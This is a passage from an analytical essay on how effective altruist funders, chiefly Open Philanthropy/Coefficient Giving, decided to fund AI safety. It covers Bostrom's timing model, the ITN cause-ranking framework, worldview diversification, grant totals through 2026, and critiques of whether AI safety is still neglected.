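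which is true for any risk below 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. And if it added none, there would be no reason to accept any risk at all. A critic who dismisses forecasts of extinction as speculative futurism should be equally wary of this cure for ageing.

In practice people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. The next table gives the best delay in Bostrom's model for several starting risks. The figures come from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted online for discussion. "Progress" is the share of the remaining risk that safety research removes each year.

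| Risk if launched now | 10% progress a year | 10% progress, future years discounted at 3% | 50% progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 4.8 years |

The delay at a 20 per cent risk is short because the benefit and harm of waiting are nearly equal. Safety research at first removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk a year. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting causes a net loss of about 2 per cent of people a year. As the remaining risk shrinks, launching soon becomes the better choice.

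The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom gets the death rate of 2.5 per cent by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, in old age, and could still benefit after a delay of a few years. If Bostrom's formula uses the actual death rate, the best delay at a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress rises from eight months to roughly a decade. At a 5 per cent risk, launching at once is still best under the formula.

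In Bostrom's more detailed models, the better course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, because researchers can test the actual system. Launching early also suits people who are old, ill or poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait. But he warns that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban, and says the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

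These delays are far shorter than those in *Astronomical Waste*, mostly because the new model leaves out future people. Bostrom estimated in that paper that lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth waiting more than ten million years. In the new model, the same reduction is worth waiting about five months, or a little over a year at the actual death rate.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom as a major influence, finds this reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the calculation leaves out what living people want. Many of them care about future generations, and he thinks hardly anyone would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a subject Bostrom does not discuss. In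 an online exchange about *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that he does not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated moral view and thinks its implications are worth working out.

For a donor who does take that stance, the model is a reason for caution about funding campaigns for a long pause, but it supports funding safety research. Suppose launching now would carry a 50 per cent risk. If researchers remove 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years and then accept a risk of about 19 per cent. If they remove 50 per cent a year, the wait falls to 3.9 years and the risk at launch to about 3 per cent.

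## How funders turned the argument into rankings and grants

A foundation that takes extinction seriously still has to weigh it against malaria, factory farming and everything else it could fund. Effective altruists usually begin with cause prioritisation, ranking problem areas before choosing charities. Their standard method is the ITN framework, which ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving.

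### Three ratios

Informally, a cause does well if it matters a great deal, if extra effort would make progress, and if few others are working on it. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave these criteria exact definitions in 2014, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains how to use them:

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
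- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply the three factors, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness matters because the same sum increases a small field's budget by a larger percentage. A million dollars doubles a budget of a million, but adds only 0.1 per cent to a budget of a billion.

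Suppose, in round numbers, that malaria kills 600,000 people a year and the world spends $3 billion a year fighting it. Increasing that spending by 1 per cent costs $30 million. If the extra money saves one life per $5,500, GiveWell's figure for bednets, it prevents about 0.9 per cent of the deaths. For AI, suppose that the world spends $1 billion a year on safety and, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent and another $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. Increasing spending by 1 per cent then costs $10 million and solves 0.01 per cent of the problem.

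| | Malaria | AI risk, counting people now alive | AI risk, counting 10^14 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving 1% of the problem | 6,000 | 80,000 | 1 billion |
| Share solved by 1% more spending | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Cost of 1% more spending | $30 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost per life saved | about $5,500 | $12,500 | $1 |

The two AI columns have the same tractability and neglectedness. They differ only in importance, which depends on whom the donor counts, and that choice alone reverses the ranking. The same choice affects how animal causes rank. A donor who gives hens no weight will put the importance of factory farming near zero, however neglected it is.

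80,000 Hours replaces these quantities with scores, in which two extra points mean ten times as much. It scores importance using a table of equivalents. For example, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point scores the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. If that health benefit lasted a century, it would add up to 100 billion healthy years. This is about thirty times what people now alive would gain from the cut in risk (80 million lives, with 40 years left in each), but hundreds of times less than the gain if 10^14 future lives count. This equivalence is therefore a moral compromise, and anyone who simply adds up the scores adopts it. 80,000 Hours says that it takes a longtermist perspective and that such trade-offs are extremely uncertain, and it invites readers with other values to define importance differently.

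The scores also depend on how broadly someone defines a problem. "Combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an unusually good part of global health to work on. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two causes differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. Some of its scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times more pressing than another, which it does not believe.

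### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky resisted the case for AI safety for years. He first heard it in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from supporters of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). GiveWell (2010) published his view that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, though he was open to changing his mind. Karnofsky (2012) then explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

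The institute hoped to work out in theory how to give a superintelligent AI goals that suited humanity. Karnofsky thought that even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory, an AI built on it would have a more than 90 per cent chance of ending in disaster, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, a superintelligent "tool" that would give advice and leave the decisions to people, much as Google Maps displays the best route but doesn't drive the car. The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent" that acts on its own conclusions. Karnofsky also argued that AI could develop in so many ways that any theory written in 2012 would probably be irrelevant.

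Karnofsky also had doubts about the institute itself. It had few endorsements from relevant experts, and its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational without having the achievements to show it. In 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080, someone stole $118,803 from it. Supporters often told Karnofsky that the stakes made even a tiny chance of success worth funding. He rejected this argument, as did the institute's most prominent figures. But he considered reducing the risk of extinction a promising cause, and suggested that donors who cared about it set money aside for other organisations to use later.

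Karnofsky later explained his change of mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any topic so important would have experts, and that if they ignored the institute, they probably had good counterarguments. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question, or afraid of seeming unserious, and had no particular rebuttal.

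Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky thought its message was much the same as the institute's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. But Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading textbook on AI, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem, and the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky. None of the critics used his distinction between tools and agents. He also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and began to think that agents might be easier to build than tools. The worry was justified: chatbots that only answered questions came first, but companies soon turned the same models into agents.

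Meanwhile his foundation had begun what it calls a shallow investigation, a brief look at a possible cause. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described a tiny field in 2015. MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research grants, which drew about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million. The investigators looked for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for and found most of what they read unconvincing. They also saw a good reason to wait, because the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away and people closer to the time might do the important work regardless of what anyone did in 2015.

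The decision came in May 2016, when Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post with the same title as the investigation, that AI met all three criteria:

- On importance, he saw at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years.
- On neglectedness, he found that companies and universities were spending heavily on AI but very little on its risks, and that no other private funder of similar size was working on them.
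- Tractability had been his biggest reservation, since research on such a distant technology "could easily be futile". He now thought that researchers had identified technical problems worth working on, and that a foundation could at least help a field to grow.

He committed the foundation's senior staff to the cause more than its money, because there were few projects ready to fund.

Much of this depends on Karnofsky's explanation that the experts were silent because no established field could claim the relevant expertise. The risks combined technical and social questions that belonged to no branch of computer science, and he knew of no one who had thought about them more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. The explanation is plausible, since silence is evidence against a danger only if the experts have studied it. But it also removed the outside check he had relied on in 2012. He resolved to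 give more weight to arguments that effective altruists took seriously, so the movement's existing belief in the risk became part of the evidence for it.

Karnofsky listed this problem, the danger of an "echo chamber", among his reservations. He and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers for conversations, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but most of the researchers had spent little time on the question, and a few prominent people who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. The conversations are reasonable evidence that AI researchers had no decisive objection, but weak evidence that the risk was large.

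Ten years later, his forecast of transformative AI looks cautious. This supports his judgement of the technology but does not show whether the grants have made anyone safer.

### Betting on hits

Open Philanthropy had explained its willingness to take such bets, which it called "hits-based giving", a month earlier. The idea comes from venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. The foundation considers a $1 million grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths as good as one that is certain to prevent 500, because the two have the same expected value. It will fund projects that are more than 90 per cent likely to fail if success would do enough good.

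Open Philanthropy's best example of a philanthropic hit is the Rockefeller Foundation's early support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving more than a billion people from starvation. Another is Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Neither project started with strong evidence behind it. Open Philanthropy concluded that a funder looking for hits should not demand such evidence, defer to experts or conventional wisdom, or expect to be able to justify every grant in writing.

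The approach works well for a portfolio of independent projects. If a foundation makes fifty grants, each with a 10 per cent chance of great success, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. AI safety grants don't spread the risk like this, because they all depend on the same event. If AI would never have caused a catastrophe, no safety grant can prevent one, and if every grant relies on the same mistaken idea of how advanced AI works, they may all fail together.

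A venture capitalist also finds out which investments succeeded, and the Rockefeller Foundation could see harvests rise. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) shows how little of this feedback AI safety grants provide. It lists more than 100,000 lives saved by health grants among Coefficient Giving's successes, but for AI it can cite only the growth of the field. In 2019, the foundation gave $250,000 to what became MATS, an AI safety training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains about 100 at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. That is an impressive return if the field reduces the risk, but the number of people working on a problem doesn't measure progress in solving it.

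The foundation's health staff can hold each grant to their threshold of $100 per year of healthy life, but its longtermist staff have had to compare grants with each other. When FTX collapsed in 2022 and other money became scarce, they ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months by asking which of any two they would make if they could make only one. They estimated that about 55 per cent of the money would have met their new standard. They had also tried to calculate how much each dollar lowered the chance of existential catastrophe, but had not produced recommendations they trusted enough to follow. So the astronomical numbers may explain why the foundation has a budget for AI safety, but its staff have not been able to use them to choose grants.

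### Refusing to let the largest number win

If the foundation had followed those numbers strictly, it would have stopped buying bednets. It kept buying them because of a policy called worldview diversification, under which it divides its money between moral outlooks instead of giving all of it to the one whose grants are expected to do the most good.

Karnofsky introduced the policy in December 2016 with an example about hens. GiveWell estimated that bednets saved a year of human life for about $100, and the foundation estimated that campaigns against cages spared more than 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gained two years that were 25 per cent better, the campaigns produced the equivalent of a year of hen life for every cent. They would then do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, 100 times as much if it matters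 a hundredth as much, and no good if hens don't matter. Further research on cages won't settle how much hens matter.

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky gave two main reasons for dividing the money. One is that each cause runs out of excellent projects. He guessed that in a cause like AI risk or farm animal welfare, where tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities, spending ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a foundation can choose among ten outlooks, and a tenth of its budget does 5 units of good under the best outlook and 1 unit under each of the other nine. Dividing the budget equally produces 5 + 9 = 14 units, while spending it all on the best outlook produces only 10, twice what a tenth of the budget would do there.

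But if the best outlook is 10,000 times as good as the others, concentrating the money produces 20,000 units and dividing it produces 10,009. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument for dividing the money works only when the outlooks are roughly comparable. A longtermist who believes the calculation with 10^24 lives will say the outlooks are far from comparable, and that the far future should get the money even if the case for it is 99 per cent likely to be mistaken. Karnofsky replied that he doubted this whole way of calculating and that, after accounting for those doubts, he thought the plausible outlooks were in the same range.

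Karnofsky's other reason treats the outlooks as people who disagree but must settle how to share money before any of them knows who will be rich. They might well agree that whoever ends up with a fortune should spend some of it on what the others care about. By his estimate of diminishing returns, the rich person's favourite cause would lose at most about half of the good it could have received, while the others' causes would gain enormously.

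Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now relies mainly on a related claim, that some moral outlooks cannot be compared on a common scale. It recognises four outlooks: improving the health and well-being of people today, preventing global catastrophes, speeding up science and technology, and including animals. The foundation divides its money among them according to how credible it finds each one, and accepts that it will not do the most good possible by any single standard.

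Separate budgets keep bednets from losing their funding to the cause with the largest estimated benefit, but Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that they can miss changes every outlook would welcome. Suppose two vaccine projects are each 90 per cent as good as bednets at saving lives today, and 90 per cent as good as the best AI safety grant at preventing catastrophe. The health budget will go to bednets and the catastrophe budget to AI safety, since each scores 100 rather than 90 by its own measure. But if each budget were spent on one of the vaccines instead, both outlooks would get 90 from each project, or 180 in total, instead of 100. The people managing the budgets could solve this by trading with each other, but Sempere considers such trades a patch on a flawed method, and finding them requires some of the comparisons between causes that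 the policy was meant to avoid.

The policy also doesn't specify how much each outlook should get. The foundation's leaders and advisers judge each outlook's "credibility", and a small change in their judgement can move hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Where the money went

Most of that money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose private foundation is Good Ventures. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gave totals for its work on technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The next table compares these totals with Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants and with GiveWell's grants from all its donors.

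| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's grants, from all donors | – | $418 million | likely to approach or exceed $1 billion |

The chief executive had warned in the March letter that the foundation's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, but the foundation then committed $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025. It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Staff approved a $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. The grant is for an institute that will encourage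 leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Spending on global health grew too. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced in July that Coefficient Giving would provide $1 billion for GiveWell's grants. Coefficient Giving says its largest grant ever is for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a $276 million project it is funding with GiveWell. With more money to spend, GiveWell lowered its threshold for funding programmes from eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark to six times.

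These figures contradict the claim that AI has pushed the poor out of effective altruist philanthropy. The largest funder increased its spending on both, and Forbes India reports that by late 2025 Tuna and Moskovitz had given more to global health than to any other cause. But AI safety's share of Coefficient Giving's budget rose from roughly a quarter in 2024 to a third in 2025, and the foundation admits that its causes still compete for some of the same money. At $5,500 a life, the $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 could have bought enough bednets to save about 180,000 people. The real number would be lower, because GiveWell would have to fund less cost-effective programmes, though it says it still has far more good opportunities than money.

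### Is AI safety still neglected?

In November 2026, the writer Jacob Davis used effective altruism's own criteria to argue, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, that AI safety is no longer neglected and not clearly tractable. Davis also argued that the grants mainly support a community of effective altruists.

Davis's figures make the imbalance look larger than the foundation's do. Using a public database of grants, Davis found that Coefficient Giving granted roughly $840 million in 2025, of which nearly $490 million (58 per cent) went to "long-term and existential risk" and about $150 million to global health and development. The foundation's own totals imply a share of one third for AI safety.

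Part of the difference comes from how the grants are categorized. Adding biosecurity to the foundation's figure for AI safety gives $416 million, and spending on AI policy or the effective altruism movement might account for the other $74 million. The totals also differ, since the foundation says it directed over $1 billion that year. The database may be missing some grants, or it may exclude the more than $200 million that came from donors other than Good Ventures. Either way, both sets of figures show long-term risk receiving far more than a token share in 2025, the year before the $1 billion commitment to GiveWell.

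Davis argues that the problem is not neglected, citing Anthropic's public share offering, which valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. But a company's value reflects what investors expect it to earn, and is weak evidence of how much anyone spends on making AI safe. A tobacco company can be worth a fortune while research on lung cancer is short of money. Tuna told Forbes India that "hundreds of billions of dollars" are going into making AI more capable. If the figure is $300 billion, the foundation's $1 billion for safety is a third of one per cent of it. Spending on AI can also make spending on AI safety more urgent.

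The growth in safety funding is a better argument for Davis's conclusion. The field had a few million dollars a year in 2015 and now gets over $1 billion from a single foundation. In the ITN formula, an extra dollar is therefore a proportional increase hundreds of times smaller than it was in 2015. By Karnofsky's 2016 estimate, the most recent tenfold rise in spending would only have doubled the good done.

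The foundation replies that the other two factors have risen. It thinks dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, and that more capable models have given researchers real systems to test their ideas on. It also says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. That shows the field has work to do, but it only partly supports more funding, because when people are scarce, extra grants may raise salaries more than they increase research.

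On tractability, Davis notes that nobody has a reliable technical plan for safe AI, and Anthropic's head of alignment science agrees. But tractability in the ITN framework means the progress that extra resources would bring, and a problem can be far from solved and still respond to effort. Doctors learned to keep AIDS patients alive without having a cure. Some safety grants fund work that doesn't require a solution, such as monitoring AI systems or measuring what they can do.

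Davis's more serious charge is that safety research can make AI more powerful. For instance, training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as a safety method, but it also made chatbots much more useful. Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, when the laboratory presented itself as focused on safety. If such work speeds up the development of dangerous systems, its tractability could be negative, and under the formula a larger budget would then mean greater harm. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The objection applies more strongly to research that companies can use in their products than to outside testing or policy work.

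Some research supports the complaint that grants circulate within the movement. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe a community with close ties to its main donors and a shared culture that critics have called a "near-monoculture". Open Philanthropy knowingly accepted this risk in 2016, when Karnofsky wrote that he shared a house with people from the movement, and that refusing advice or applications from friends would exclude some of the people whose opinions he valued most. The foundation promised to disclose such ties to its decision-makers and to look for opposing views, but in 2017 it stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it works with. Some still become public, as when its chief executive, Alexander Berger, mentioned in the March 2026 letter that his wife had joined MATS as a research manager.

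Such ties don't show that a grant was bad, and the foundation had been funding MATS for years before she joined. Any funder of a small field will pay people who know one another. But outsiders can count the deaths when a malaria programme fails, whereas in AI safety the people who receive the grants, advise on them and judge the results often belong to the same community. In 2015, when Open Philanthropy helped to fund its first large round of AI safety grants, it insisted that a panel of AI researchers choose the recipients. In 2026, a typical grant needs the approval of one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

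## How the choice of subject changes the global problem

Coefficient Giving's budgets serve different groups, and the choice of group affects which harms count, what evidence is good enough and whose advice the foundation takes. Taillandier and colleagues call such groups global subjects and trace these effects in effective altruists' work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety.

### Three studies combined

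The paper combines three studies that began separately. Samantha Vanderslott interviewed 55 scientists, officials and charity workers about neglected tropical diseases, a group of about twenty illnesses that mostly affect poor people. Neil Stephens interviewed 76 scientists, funders and supporters of cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells in a tank, and observed them at work. Apolline Taillandier interviewed 46 people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. They did 40 more interviews for the joint paper: five on tropical diseases, 20 on cultured meat and 15 on AI safety.

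None of the three studies began as a study of effective altruism alone, and there is no count of how many interviewees held each opinion. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how some effective altruists reason and what they worry about, but they do not show how common any view is.

Taillandier and colleagues use the term "metric work" for building tools that classify causes, put them on a common scale and rank them. Metric work includes deciding which diseases belong in the same comparison and then calculating a cost per life saved, as well as applying the ITN framework to a new cause.

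Their broader term is "worldmaking". Effective altruists pay for technologies they consider morally valuable, challenge the authority of established experts and try to reshape whole fields of research. This changes the world their rankings describe. For example, a foundation might rank AI safety highly because hardly anyone works on it, and then pay hundreds of people to do so, which changes one of the facts the ranking was based on.

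### How malaria became a neglected disease

The paper's clearest example of metric work concerns the word "neglected". Viruses cause dengue, bacteria cause leprosy and worms cause schistosomiasis, so these diseases have little in common biologically, but they all had low standing with donors. In the early 2000s, campaigners began to call them neglected, in contrast to the "big three" of HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, to attract international funding.

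In 2015 Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, studied medical research for Giving What We Can. He wanted to know how much good one more dollar would do, rather than how much the average dollar had done. He accepted that the big three were less short of money than the other tropical diseases, but argued that they met the same criteria because they were still underfunded compared with diseases elsewhere. He therefore put both groups into one calculation.

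Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that funders spend $50 per patient on a tropical worm, $500 on malaria and $50,000 on an illness common in rich countries. Malaria looks well funded compared with the worm but badly neglected compared with the other illness. If an extra dollar prevents more deaths from malaria than from the worm, a donor who wants to save lives should choose malaria over the worm, even though campaigners coined the label to draw attention to the worm.

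GiveWell reasoned similarly in 2017, when it listed two malaria charities among its top recommendations because malaria kills many people and cheap measures such as nets can prevent the deaths. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative was also a top charity from 2011 until 2022.

The specialists had also drawn their line to raise money, so the outsiders were not distorting a natural category. Dalton's definition helps a donor decide where to send the next dollar, while the specialists' helps a health official see which patients the system has overlooked. But a ranking by lives saved favours diseases that kill over diseases that mainly disable, such as leprosy. Researchers can also test a pill or a net more easily than a better health service, and Taillandier and colleagues observe that effective altruists have usually put access to deworming pills ahead of building up public health systems.

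Dalton had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had not worked on tropical diseases before. Several interviewees were uneasy about this sort of outside judgement. One said that the movement's main advocates had no professional background in the causes they promoted and that "everybody is self-taught", but thought they had largely made up for it.

### Different subjects, different standards of evidence

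Effective altruists who work on tropical diseases mostly fund existing treatments, and one of them compared the job to managing a supply line. But supporters of cultured meat have to back a product that still barely exists. Scientists produced the first laboratory-grown burger in 2013, and small quantities of cultured meat went on sale in Singapore in 2020 and the United States in 2023. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to farmed meat, predicted that cultured meat could compete on price in about a decade. Animal Charity Evaluators, which evaluates animal charities much as GiveWell evaluates health charities, thought 10 to 70 years was more realistic. It considered its own estimate of one cultured meat charity's cost-effectiveness too speculative, but still gave the charity "standout" status because the possible benefit to animals was so large.

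Supporters of cultured meat expect shoppers to switch once it is as cheap and tasty as ordinary meat, so nobody would have to change their moral views. Other responses to animal suffering include the campaigns that spared hundreds of millions of hens from cages by putting pressure on companies. Both approaches serve sentient beings, so choosing sentient beings as the subject does not by itself settle what to fund.

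The evidence is even thinner for AI safety. One interviewee, a graduate student in computer science, had rejected the arguments for a while because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He told the researchers that "thinking more about population ethics" persuaded him to work on AI safety. He said he decided that AI was an important problem because he had changed his mind about how much future people's welfare matters. The table compares the three cases, mostly as Taillandier and colleagues describe them.

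| | Tropical diseases | Cultured meat | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The global poor | Sentient beings | Future people |
| Harm counted | Illness and early death | Animal suffering | Human extinction |
| Measure | Health gained per extra dollar | Expected fall in demand for farmed meat | Expected well-being of future people |
| Evidence | Randomised trials and cost data | Consumer studies and forecasts of price | Arguments, forecasts and talks with researchers |
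| Accepted experts | Charity evaluators, often ahead of disease specialists | Charity evaluators and start-up founders | Bostrom and MIRI's staff at first, then academics with new safety grants |
| Favoured intervention | Distributing nets and pills | Funding research and start-ups | Building a research field |

People inside the movement notice that standards of evidence vary. One interviewee doubted that malaria charities had the highest expected value but still gave mainly to them, because the longtermist alternatives relied on figures that seemed "like magic numbers". Another complained that randomised trials were expensive and often found hardly any effect, and thought people had grown tired of that level of rigour. But disappointment with trials does not make a cause without trials any better supported, and a donor who moves from malaria to AI for this reason is only ignoring the uncertainty.

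### Paying for experts

AI safety had few recognised experts, so its funders tried to develop more. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy announced $5.6 million over five years to launch a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) explains that a well-funded centre at a major university should help make safety an established part of machine learning. The staff also recorded a forecast so they could later check their judgement. They gave a 50 per cent chance that two years later the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the foundation's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation.

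The forecast shows how hard it is to measure progress when there are no deaths to count. The foundation could check whether the centre had grown and whether people the foundation trusted respected it, but neither would show that AI had become safer.

Taillandier and colleagues write that the foundation gave the Berkeley centre $211 million between 2016 and 2023, but the foundation's grant pages show a much smaller total. After the launch grant, Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019) records $200,000, and Open Philanthropy lists a five-year renewal in 2021 that now stands at $12 million. Those three grants total $17.7 million. Adding Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* (2017) and three later grants to the same non-profit for assisting the centre brings the total above $20 million. The paper may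 have a misplaced decimal point, since $21.1 million would be about right. The lower figure still supports the argument that philanthropists helped to build this field, because it was a large sum for a subject whose two best-known institutes each had about $1 million a year in 2015.

Money affects researchers' choices as well as funders' rankings. A professor of computer science said that a better person might spend more time on AI safety, but that doing so would mean losing funding and supporting fewer students. Grants like the one to Berkeley make it easier for other professors to work on AI safety without that loss.

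Taillandier and colleagues attribute effective altruists' move from bednets to AI to struggles between people with conflicting moral and economic expectations, not simply to following their principles to a logical conclusion. A researcher at Open Philanthropy described "a little bit of a disconnect" between leaders who had become more interested in existential risk and the rest of the community. This account is plausible, but the three cases differ in many ways besides their subjects. Bednets work now, cultured meat is a costly novelty and superintelligence is a forecast. Keeping the technology the same makes it easier to see how much difference the subject itself makes.

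### One technology, several problems

If AI compresses several decades of biological research into a few years, someone who acts for future people will mainly ask whether this could cause extinction, perhaps because an AI system escapes control or someone designs a pathogen that nobody survives. Someone who acts for people now alive will also fear disasters that leave survivors, and will want new cures sooner.

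For the global poor, the main question may be who gets the medicines that AI helps develop. A cure is of little use in a country that cannot test it, approve it or deliver it to rural clinics. AI could also take away the jobs that are lifting people out of poverty, even if every system worked as its makers intended.

The problem changes again if the subject is sentient beings. AI might let laboratories replace animal tests with computer models, or it might produce so many new drugs to try that laboratories use more animals than before. It could lower the price of cultured meat, but it could also help farmers keep more hens with fewer workers. If some AI systems can feel, their treatment becomes part of the problem too. Restrictions that protect future humans might then harm the systems they apply to.

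Coefficient Giving has begun to fund work on the version of the problem that concerns the global poor. Its call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, which closed in August 2026, offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how AI might change health and living standards. The foundation admitted that most of its health grants had assumed that the future would be much like the past. The call covers outcomes that are "not catastrophic or human extinction-level but still discontinuous", meaning a sharp break with the past, while a separate fund covers catastrophic risks.

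Two of the foundation's scenarios show how the problem differs for people in poor countries. In one, AI speeds up drug discovery but not clinical trials, regulation or manufacturing, which then delay new drugs. A grant might pay for trial facilities in poor countries, because these take years to build. In the other, AI takes over call-centre work and outsourced programming, and factories move back to rich countries. Poor countries would lose a common route out of poverty, and their governments would collect less tax from wages just as more people needed help. The foundation's examples of suitable projects include research on other taxes, quarterly tracking of jobs and incomes in exposed industries, and a small team inside a government to redesign its cash payments.

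The relevant expertise changes too. For these projects a funder needs tax economists, drug regulators and researchers in the countries concerned, and a specialist in AI alignment would have little to offer. The foundation says it will still ask who benefits, by how much, at what cost and compared with what alternative. For a tax reform, it can hope for a usable answer within a few years.

The call is worth at most about 3 per cent of the more than $1 billion that the foundation expected to spend on AI safety, security and field-building in 2026. The foundation also funds work to help the poor, including a $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's grants. But nearly all of that work addresses problems other than AI, while the foundation's AI funding goes almost entirely towards reducing the risk of catastrophe.

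Two foundations can also act for the same people but disagree about the problem. In *Catalyzing Equitable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use*, the Gates Foundation argues that poorer countries should help create AI tools and benefit from them. Coefficient Giving's call excludes projects meant to use AI as a tool for health or education, although the foundation funds some of these elsewhere. Both problems are real, since a health worker with a good diagnostic app may still live in a country whose main export industry has collapsed.

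### When the subject reverses the decision

The choice of subject can reverse a decision even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose that malaria kills 600,000 people a year and that advanced AI would end the disease as soon as the technology arrived. Suppose also that extra safety checks would lower the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points but delay the technology by two years, during which 1.2 million people would die of malaria.

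| Whom the donor counts | Expected lives saved by the checks | Lives lost to malaria | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poorest billion people | 500,000 | 1.2 million | No delay |
| All eight billion people alive | 4 million | 1.2 million | Delay |
| 10^14 future people | 50 billion | 1.2 million | Delay |

The figures are invented. Hardly anyone believes that only the poor matter, but a programme officer whose budget is for the global poor has to decide almost as if that were true. That officer could reasonably oppose a delay that a colleague at the same foundation was paying campaigners to support. On the bottom row, the checks would be worth a delay of more than 80,000 years. Conclusions like this led Shulman and Thornley to say that longtermism overshoots.

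### "Humanity" in the 2023 statement

People who warn about AI often avoid choosing among these groups by speaking of humanity as a whole. The best-known example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

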